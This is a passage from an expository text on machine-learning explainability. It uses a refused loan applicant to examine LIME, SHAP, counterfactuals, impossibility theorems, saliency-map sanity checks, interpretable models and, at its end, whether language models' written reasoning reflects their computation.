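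The result can also depend on how far the copies are from the original. Suppose Marta's score s drops by 0.1 once she has been at her address for more than seven months, and her time there has no other effect. She has been there for four months. Copies at three, four and five months all get the same score, so the slope is zero and her time there seems irrelevant. Copies at zero, four and eight months give a slope of −0.0125 per month. Both figures are correct, so the bank could choose the one it preferred.

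Someone also has to choose which output to explain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME fits a probability with a straight line, which can go below 0 or above 1. Fitting the underlying score s avoids this, but the slopes then describe changes in s, which mean less to a customer than changes in her estimated risk.

### SHAP

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each input a share of the credit for an output. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

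φ_i = sum over all sets T of the other inputs of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T and i) − v(T)]

Here |T| is the number of inputs in T, and v(T) is the model's average output when only the inputs in T are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in T come before i if someone reveals all n inputs in random order. The credit for i is therefore the average change in the expected output when i is revealed. The credits add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output.

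With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so

φ_1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

and the formula for φ_2 is the same with the inputs swapped.

To calculate v, a program has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, which it can do in two ways. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show that the choice matters. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the model returns 1.

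| Known inputs | Average output if the absent input is drawn independently | Average output if it is drawn given the known input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If someone knows that x2 is 1 and draws x1 independently, x1 is 0 half the time and the average output is 0.5. If she draws x1 given x2, x1 must be 1, because the two always match.

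With independent draws, the credit for x1 is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the credit for x2 is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. With draws conditioned on the known input, x1 and x2 each get ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

The first answer is about what the program does. Changing the value the program reads for x2 while leaving x1 alone would not change the output, so x2 gets no credit. The second is about what an observer can learn. Someone who learns that x2 is 1 can be certain that the output is 1, just as if she had learned the value of x1, so the two inputs share the credit.

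Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way and used independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, because a program's inputs cause its output and x2 has no effect on the output here. They also explain how x2 could get 0.25 even though Shapley's rule gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. That requirement applies to the table of averages, and x2 does contribute in the table's last column. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets this and certain other requirements once somebody has chosen v, but it doesn't determine which v to choose.

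Some researchers prefer the second version. Suppose a bank's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and ethnicity predicts postcode. The second version can give ethnicity some of the credit for the model's output, which the first cannot. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether this is a useful way to detect indirect influence or a paradox.

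The problem with independent draws is that they produce cases that never occur, such as (1, 0). A programmer could change only the model's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), keeping them between 0 and 1, and move the credit for x1 anywhere from 0 to 0.5 without changing any real decision.

A third version, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), takes into account which inputs affect which. If x2 is a copy because x1 causes it, setting x2 by hand doesn't change x1, and the credits are 0.5 and 0. If x2 causes x1, they are 0.25 each. This version seems the most sensible for anyone who wants to know what would happen if Marta changed something in her life, but the bank would need to know those causal relationships. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley credits name the version they used. Without that information, a customer can't tell what the credits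 measure.

### Counterfactual explanation

To find a counterfactual explanation in the strict sense, a program searches for the smallest change v to the input x, by some measure of size, that leads to a different decision for x + v.

Several such statements can be true at once. Suppose Marta owes 3,500 euros on her card and has lived at her address for four months. The bank would have approved her if she had owed just under 2,000 euros, or if she had lived there for 24 months. Her debt would have to change by about 1,500 euros, or her time at the address by 20 months. If the program measures money in euros and time in months, the change in time is smaller, since 20 is less than 1,500, but if it measures money in thousands of euros, the change in debt is smaller, since 1.5 is less than 20.

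A sensible programmer would divide each change by how much that input varies among applicants. This removes the effect of units but makes the explanation depend on who else applied. If balances typically vary by 1,000 euros and times at an address by 60 months, the changes are 1.5 and 0.33, so Marta hears about her time at her address. She might have preferred to hear about the card, because she can pay off the debt but can only wait for her time at the address to increase.

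If partial changes count in proportion, paying off half of the 1,500 euros and waiting ten months would also be enough. If the program counts how many details change, either single change is closer than this mixture. If it treats each full change as one unit and measures straight-line distance, the mixture is closest, at √(½² + ½²), or about 0.71 units. If it adds the two fractions, all three options are equally close.

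Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A weak counterfactual is any case with a different outcome. A strong one is the closest such case, so any smaller change would leave the decision as it was. Günther and colleagues say that programs in practice search for a close case without proving that it is the closest, so customers get the weak kind. Marta might therefore pay off 1,500 euros when 400 would have been enough.

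### Why credits may not show what a change would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, we can't safely infer from a positive credit that raising the input would raise the output, or from a credit of zero that the input doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

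Suppose, for example, that two models predict default from income alone. Both put Marta's risk at 0.23, and both have an average prediction of 0.11 over all applicants. A small increase in her income would lower her predicted risk in the first model and raise it in the second. SHAP credits must add up to the output minus the average, and income is the only input, so it gets 0.12 in both models. Marta can't tell from this credit whether earning more would lower her predicted risk, because the credit depends on the model's predictions for people with very different incomes.

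The theorem applies to any feature attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the output minus the average output over a set of comparison cases called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the path from a reference case to the case in question. The theorem does not cover LIME.

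The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes some cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that, for each of the two behaviours the user wants to tell apart and any continuous shape made of two linear pieces, the set of possible models includes one that shows that behaviour within the range and follows that shape outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

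Suppose a user wants to know whether risk rises or falls with income near Marta's, and decides by some rule that looks only at the credits. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability, over all possible models of the rising kind, that it correctly answers "rising". Call its sensitivity the lowest probability, over all models of the falling kind, that it correctly answers "falling". The theorem states that

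specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on each, for a total of exactly 1, and "no better than random guessing" refers to this comparison. The scores describe the worst case, so a rule that judged every possible model correctly except one of each kind could still score 0 + 0. The theorem therefore means that SHAP credits alone can't guarantee that people who read them in this way are right. It doesn't imply that those people are wrong half the time about the models that banks and hospitals use.

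The failures are not confined to strange models. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider formulas as simple as f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the credit at x = 1 is 0.25a − 1 and the slope there is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a general error rate of between 25 and 50 percent for formulas of this type. (Their statement leaves out the condition that the baseline averages zero, without which the rate can be close to nothing.)

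As an example of the risky inference, they cite a study of cancer trials. The study found Shapley values near zero for some eligibility rules and concluded that those rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That conclusion may well be true, but the Shapley values could not establish it.

### How much an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't strictly cover the bank's 800 trees, whose outputs change in flat steps. Günther and colleagues cover more types of model and explanation by asking how many possible models an explanation rules out. They start with all the models in some class that would give the observed output, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the starting set, measured by how well its models can fit randomly assigned labels.

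By this standard, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still worthless. If the bank tells Marta that it refused her because her estimated risk was 23 percent, it has reported the model's output accurately, but she learns nothing about the model beyond that output.

How much someone learns from an explanation depends on what they already know about the model. Suppose someone is told that a model returns 1 at x = 1 and has a slope of 2 there. If she knows the model is linear, it must be 2x − 1, so she knows every output. If she knows only that the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, the output at x = 1.1 must be between 1.19 and 1.21, but the output at x = −1 could be anything from −7 to 1. If she knows only that the model has a slope everywhere, she can't put any limits on its output at any other point, however close to x = 1.

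Günther and colleagues prove that slopes and weak counterfactuals are uninformative for this last class of models. SHAP credits are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Marta's credits depend only on the overall average and on the outputs for applicants who share at least one exact value with her, and a deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way. The proof assumes that inputs vary so finely that applicants almost never share an exact value. This is a fair approximation for card balances, but not for time at an address measured in whole months.

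SHAP credits are informative for a single tree of limited depth, but this result gives the bank little assurance. Its 800 trees apply six tests each, so combining them into one tree could take a depth of 4,800. At that depth, the proof requires at least 2^4800 sample points, a number with 1,445 digits, to detect any gain in information. Sums of 800 small trees are a much narrower class than all trees of that depth, and the theorem does not establish how informative the credits are for such sums.

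When inputs carry nearly the same information, their ranking can depend on chance in training. In the example where x2 copies x1, three models make identical predictions on every real case: one returns x1, another returns x2, and the third returns their average. Training might produce any of them. With independent draws, x1 ranks first in the model that returns x1 and second in the model that returns x2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties.

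The core of the proof is four lines long, and a proof assistant has checked it. Averaging the credits over many retrained models would make them stable, but x1 and x2 would then receive equal credit. At Marta's bank, retraining could change the main reason in her letter from "card balance" to "total debt" while her estimated risk stayed the same.

### The cost of computing explanations

An informative explanation may still take too long to find. Shapley's formula covers every subset of the inputs, about a million for 20 inputs and over a billion for 30. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. For such problems, every known method can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that no better method exists. *On the Computational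 Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves results of this kind for several types of neural network and for classifiers made of many decision trees.

The bank can avoid much of the difficulty by explaining the score s instead of the final yes or no. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs, and each feature's Shapley credit for a sum of models is the sum of its credits for the individual models. A program can therefore compute the credits for each small tree separately and add them up.

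In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. For models with yes-or-no inputs, they analysed how much computing time it takes to answer particular questions about a decision. One question, which corresponds to a counterfactual explanation, is how few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision. Another is how small a "sufficient reason" can be, meaning a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. They also analysed how hard it is to check a proposed sufficient reason, and to count how many ways of filling in missing inputs would lead to approval.

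| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Harder than NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting approvals | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Problems with "complete" in their labels have no known fast method, and most experts doubt that one exists.

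In a linear model such as a scorecard, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. If Marta is 8 points short and could gain 5, 4 and 2 points by changing three items, a clerk can start with the largest gain and see that two changes are enough. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Trying every combination of up to 10 changes among 100 yes-or-no inputs would take about 19 trillion runs of the network.

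The table supports the belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for some questions. It also covers only a single tree, while the bank's model has 800. The bank could merge its trees into one, but the result might be so large that even a fast method would take too long. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption common in complexity theory, that finding the smallest change is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones, such as 36 layers compared with 6. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

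These results also concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that fast computation is an imperfect substitute for understanding. A computer could instantly find the smallest change that would alter a decision made by a linear scorecard with 10,000 items, but no customer could make sense of the whole card.

### Short explanations and their errors

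Other theorems limit how accurate a short explanation can be, however long anyone spends looking for it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and proves that any shorter explanation must be wrong about at least one input. The proof is almost immediate, because a shorter explanation that was right about every input would itself be a shorter program for the model.

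That guarantees only one error, which might concern one applicant in a billion. A standard counting argument shows more about how an explanation's length trades off against its errors. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible applicants, and a list of the model's decisions, with one 0 or 1 per applicant, would fill about 350 pages at 3,000 digits a page. For most possible models, no description in 0s and 1s is much shorter than that list. Even if the explanation may be wrong about 5 percent of the possible applicants, it would still take about 250 pages for most models.

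Real models are not typical of all possible models, because training finds patterns, and patterns make short descriptions possible. Some inputs also never occur, so an explanation can be shorter than the model and still correct for every case that does. In the example where x2 always copies x1, a programmer could make the model do something very complicated whenever the two differ. "It returns x1" would then be far shorter than the model and correct for every real case. *The Limits of AI Explainability* is therefore wrong to claim that a shorter explanation must have some error even on average over the cases that do occur.

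*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a trade-off among the complexity of the environment, the system's performance, complete faithfulness and interpretability, for any type of explanation and for systems whose outputs involve chance. Roughly, a system that performs well in a complicated environment has to be complicated too, so a completely faithful account of its behaviour can't also be simple. This is a serious objection to the House of Lords committee's demand for a full explanation. The result matters less to Marta, who doesn't need an account of how the bank's model would treat everyone else.

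### Defined questions and restricted models

None of these theorems prevents the bank from answering a specific question by rerunning its model, such as how the decision would change if only Marta's card balance changed. A tree that applies six tests to each applicant contains at most 63 tests, so 800 trees contain at most 50,400. Even if every test concerned card balances, they would divide the possible balances into at most 50,401 ranges, and the prediction is constant within each range. Running the model once per range would take a computer seconds or minutes. This would give the exact balance at which the decision changes and prove that no smaller repayment would be enough, so Marta would have a strong counterfactual for that one input.

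Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first define what they want to know and then query the model directly. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether small changes to ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, can change the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

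The number of runs needed rises steeply as more inputs change together. If the bank's 50,400 tests were split evenly between two inputs, covering every combination could take about 635 million runs. With three inputs, it could take 4.7 trillion.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, the list of a model's slopes at a case, always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, while SHAP may not show this. Günther and colleagues show that slopes are also informative about a wider area if the developer guarantees that they are limited in size and change only slowly near the case. A rule that holds without exception over a whole region is informative for decision trees of any depth. For example, the bank might be able to prove that it refuses everyone who has lived at their address for under seven months and owes more than 3,100 euros.

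The other way to avoid the limits in these theorems is to restrict the model. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, as a scorecard is, SHAP with independent draws gives each input exactly the points it earned minus the average points for that input. Marta could then learn how many points she lost, compared with other applicants, for her short time at the address, but she could also learn this from the scorecard. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple.

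## Laboratory tests of explanation methods and of simpler models

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP credits can mislead, but a worst-case proof doesn't show how well explanation methods work on the networks people build. Researchers have tested this by scrambling networks to see whether the explanations changed, and by comparing explanations of X-rays with the places radiologists marked.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

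An explanation of an image classifier is often a heatmap, a copy of the picture in which bright colours mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Usually nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be, but one crude check is to replace the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. This erases what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflected that learning should change a great deal.

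In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on several networks, scrambling the layers one after another, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what shoes have in common, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

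The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which shows where in the picture the features that raised the network's score appear. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network.

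Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several layers, the bird was still visible in the heatmap, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was unrelated to the original. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies a slope by the difference between the pixel's value and its value in a reference picture. If a white digit sits on a black background and the reference is black, the background gets no credit, so the digit shows up whatever the network does.

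*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. So a method that fails on one task may be useful on another. Passing the test also proves little, since a heatmap can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

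Another check is to remove the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrain the network, and see how much accuracy it loses. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that Hooker and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. All these failures are accidental, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

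### Random baselines for internal features

Researchers who study language models often try to interpret the network's internal activity instead of scoring its inputs. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as legal terms. They grade a feature by having one language model describe the texts that activate it and another use the description to guess which other texts will.

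Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from trained models. This can happen because a random network still preserves information about which word it received, and a feature that responds only to "contract" is easy to describe. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. The scores therefore measured a real property of the features, but not what the model had learned.

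*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high grades on a random network, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point. The paper suggests also checking whether features reappear after retraining.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 on the description test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When a single feature had to identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. They were 0.73 and 0.72 on an editing test, in which researchers alter features so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

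These near-ties are less damaging than they seem, because the strongest baseline was only partly random. It started each feature in a random direction and let training turn it by up to 37 degrees. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, that is enough to turn a feature a long way towards almost any target. For a target at right angles to the starting direction, the cosine similarity can rise from 0 to 0.6. When the directions were fixed, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58 percent of the variation in the model's activity instead of 85 percent. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly found that, in an image model, trained autoencoders beat ones with random directions in every setting while using fewer features at a time.

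A test by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss because they generated artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could count how many the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four still reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which researchers might have taken as a sign of success. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how the field measures success, not a verdict against autoencoders.

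*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers many such results. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis showed apparent activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots in the brain without allowing for chance. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised network and reporting how the results compare.

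Marta's bank could easily run this test. It could shuffle the repayment records, train 800 new trees on them, generate her letter again, and repeat the process a few dozen times. If the letter nearly always cited her card balance, its reasons would have little to do with anything the model had learned about borrowers.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost all routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

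Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four sets of data. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan applications, which had twenty facts each. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same positions. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored whole patches of the image, but the rankings from two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

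Chance overlap inflates some of the milder results. Two methods that each picked five of the seven facts at random would still share 3.6 on average.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of the responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* responds that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. For instance, the two versions of SHAP can divide the credit for one output differently and both be correct. The paper advises checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same comparison cases before drawing conclusions from a disagreement. This is sound advice for engineers, but Marta cannot make those checks from a letter that gives only a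 "main reason", and another method might have produced a different one.

Developers could also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Customers would then get fewer conflicting letters, but the agreement would not show that the letters were right unless the training had also made the model simpler.

### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

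In medicine, heatmaps can be checked against an outside standard, because radiologists can mark where a disease is visible. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays, and all seven located findings significantly less well than the radiologists did.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the comparison with two networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the diseased area 57.5 percent of the time for the better network and 38.1 percent for the other. For radiologists, the figure was 88.8 percent. Results varied widely by condition. The better network's heatmaps located an enlarged heart 96 percent of the time at the training hospital, but thickening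 of the lung's lining only 5 percent of the time in Hanoi.

A heatmap can miss the diseased area because the network itself relied on something else. If a network had learned to recognise pneumonia from a label in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, and a doctor would want to know that. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also asked whether heatmaps could reveal which of a network's findings were wrong. About half to two-thirds of the findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, so a good warning would have been valuable.

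They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders or background. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scored higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are for the better network. Its confidence is how far its score exceeded the cut-off.

| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Network's own confidence |
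|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the heatmaps to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011 on this scale, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the better network worse. Concentrated heatmaps were associated slightly with mistakes at the training hospital but with correct findings in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital was misleading in Hanoi. Confidence was a modest guide to errors, but a better one than the heatmaps. In Hanoi, 57 percent of the better network's findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42 percent, compared with 50 percent for the half with the most concentrated heatmaps.

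Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test on both networks, so its heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned. The heatmaps failed to expose mistakes because a network also responds strongly to some part of the chest when it confidently raises a false alarm.

However, the measure was so coarse that a heatmap highlighting the wrong lung would have scored well, although a radiologist might have noticed the error. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps.

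### Whether an approximation is good enough

Boris Babic, who later argued for a right to justification, criticised post hoc explanation in a 2021 *Science* article with Gerke and other colleagues. They point out that a simple approximation of a black box must sometimes be wrong about it, since a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. They think such approximations are likely to give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works, and could mislead investigators after a mistake. They would rather have regulators require clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let users see how the output changes when they vary the inputs.

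*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even approximations can help users understand how a system behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first claim is plausible, because a rough account that holds for most scans might teach a doctor which kinds of scan the system handles badly. The claim about accuracy has to be tested in trials. The claim about justification is the weakest. In the X-ray study, false alarms usually came with heatmaps as plausible as those for correct findings, so a doctor who shows a patient such a heatmap gives her little reason to believe the diagnosis.

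*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximations only in science. Critics usually ask how well an explanation matches the model, but a biologist wants to learn about the disease. If an explanation suggests that a certain protein matters, an experiment can test this, whether or not the model relied on that protein. Babic and colleagues also accept this use, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. This doesn't help Marta, because nobody will run an experiment to find out whether her letter was right.

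*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding which explanations to trust. A method should first explain relevantly similar cases consistently, and different methods should then agree with one another. The paper quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies".

Agreement between explanation methods means more when the methods are independent. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad is just the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, so the second result adds little to the first. An edge detector would also give consistent results, even though it ignores the model. The criteria are sensible, but they also need a scrambling test to exclude methods like this.

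### Rudin's proposal

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. She also suggested a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

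One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. She and her colleagues found a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see from the list that his age and sex count against him, and can object.

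Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about some decisions. If a hospital must choose which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people should be able to see how the hospital allocates the machines.

### Why a simple accurate model often exists

Rudin thinks accuracy is seldom the obstacle, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

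R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error rate, and ε is the loss of accuracy someone is willing to accept. If the best model misclassifies 20 percent of applicants and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21 percent.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr explained in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) why a large set is good news. Suppose that a fraction r of all the models belongs to the set, and that m of the models are simple and scattered through the class as if at random. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is then

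1 − (1 − r)^m

With 500 simple models, the chance is 99.3 percent if r is 1 percent and 0.5 percent if r is 1 in 100,000.

Simple models are not a random sample, because none of them can express certain patterns. It is also hard to measure r for a large class of models, so researchers look for indirect signs, chiefly whether very different training methods reach about the same accuracy. Loans are a promising case, because many people default after an illness or job loss that no model, simple or complicated, could have predicted from the application form.

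The same fact is awkward for the bank. Two models that are each wrong about 20 percent of applicants can disagree about as many as 40 percent of them, so an equally accurate model might have approved Marta, and the bank can't use accuracy to defend choosing one over the other. But it is free to choose a model whose reasons it is willing to defend, such as one that ignores how recently people moved.

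### How much accuracy simple models lose

Comparisons on tabular data, meaning rows of cases with columns of named facts, mostly support Rudin. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In 2025 Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

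The explainable boosting machine is an additive model from Microsoft. In a test of predicting which people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, its developers reported an AUC of 0.928. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small trees much as Marta's bank does, got 0.927, and logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, got 0.907. So of 1,000 pairs of one high earner and one low earner, the additive model would rank about one more correctly than XGBoost and 21 more than logistic regression. The additive model's curves are easy to view on a screen, but a clerk could not add them up as she adds the points on a scorecard. Insisting on a scorecard would have meant slightly less accurate rankings in this test.

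The best black boxes have also improved. In January 2025 Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, which beat carefully tuned tree methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Matching XGBoost therefore no longer means matching the best available model, at least on small datasets. Marta's bank could find out whether simpler models do as well on its own data by fitting a scorecard, an additive model and its trees to its 200,000 old loans. London's charge that a preference for simple models can lead to deaths applies only where such a comparison shows that the simple models do worse.

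These results do not carry over to images and text. Every column in a loan file already means something, so a model can do well by combining columns in simple ways. A chest X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 inputs, and none means anything by itself. The same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, so no short rule about its brightness could detect pneumonia. Words have meanings, but these depend on the words around them, as with "good" in "not good". A model therefore needs useful features built from the pixels or words, and deep networks build these far better than anyone has managed by hand.

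Rudin and her colleagues have also tried to make image models interpretable. In 2019 they built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with patches from its training pictures, and it was only a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A user can see that the network matched the bird's head to a head in a training picture. But a deep network still computes how similar the patches are, and the user can't see whether it matched the heads by shape, colour or lighting.

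## Experiments on whether language models' written reasoning is a true trace

A network that identifies birds cannot describe how it matched two heads, but a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. If Marta's bank used one, her file might contain a page that goes from her income to her card balance to the decision to refuse the loan. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, looks like the trace that critics of black boxes ask for. Researchers have tested whether it really is such a trace by planting hints in questions, editing the written steps, and examining the model's internal activity.

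### How written steps can affect an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network runs once through all its layers to choose each token. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Within a run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later runs can use it as input and continue from there.

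Suppose a model has to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes "21, then 42, so 49". It may have needed the written 42 to add 7 to it. Or it may already have computed 49 internally and written the other numbers only because worked solutions usually contain them. It may also have used the written 42 but not the 21.

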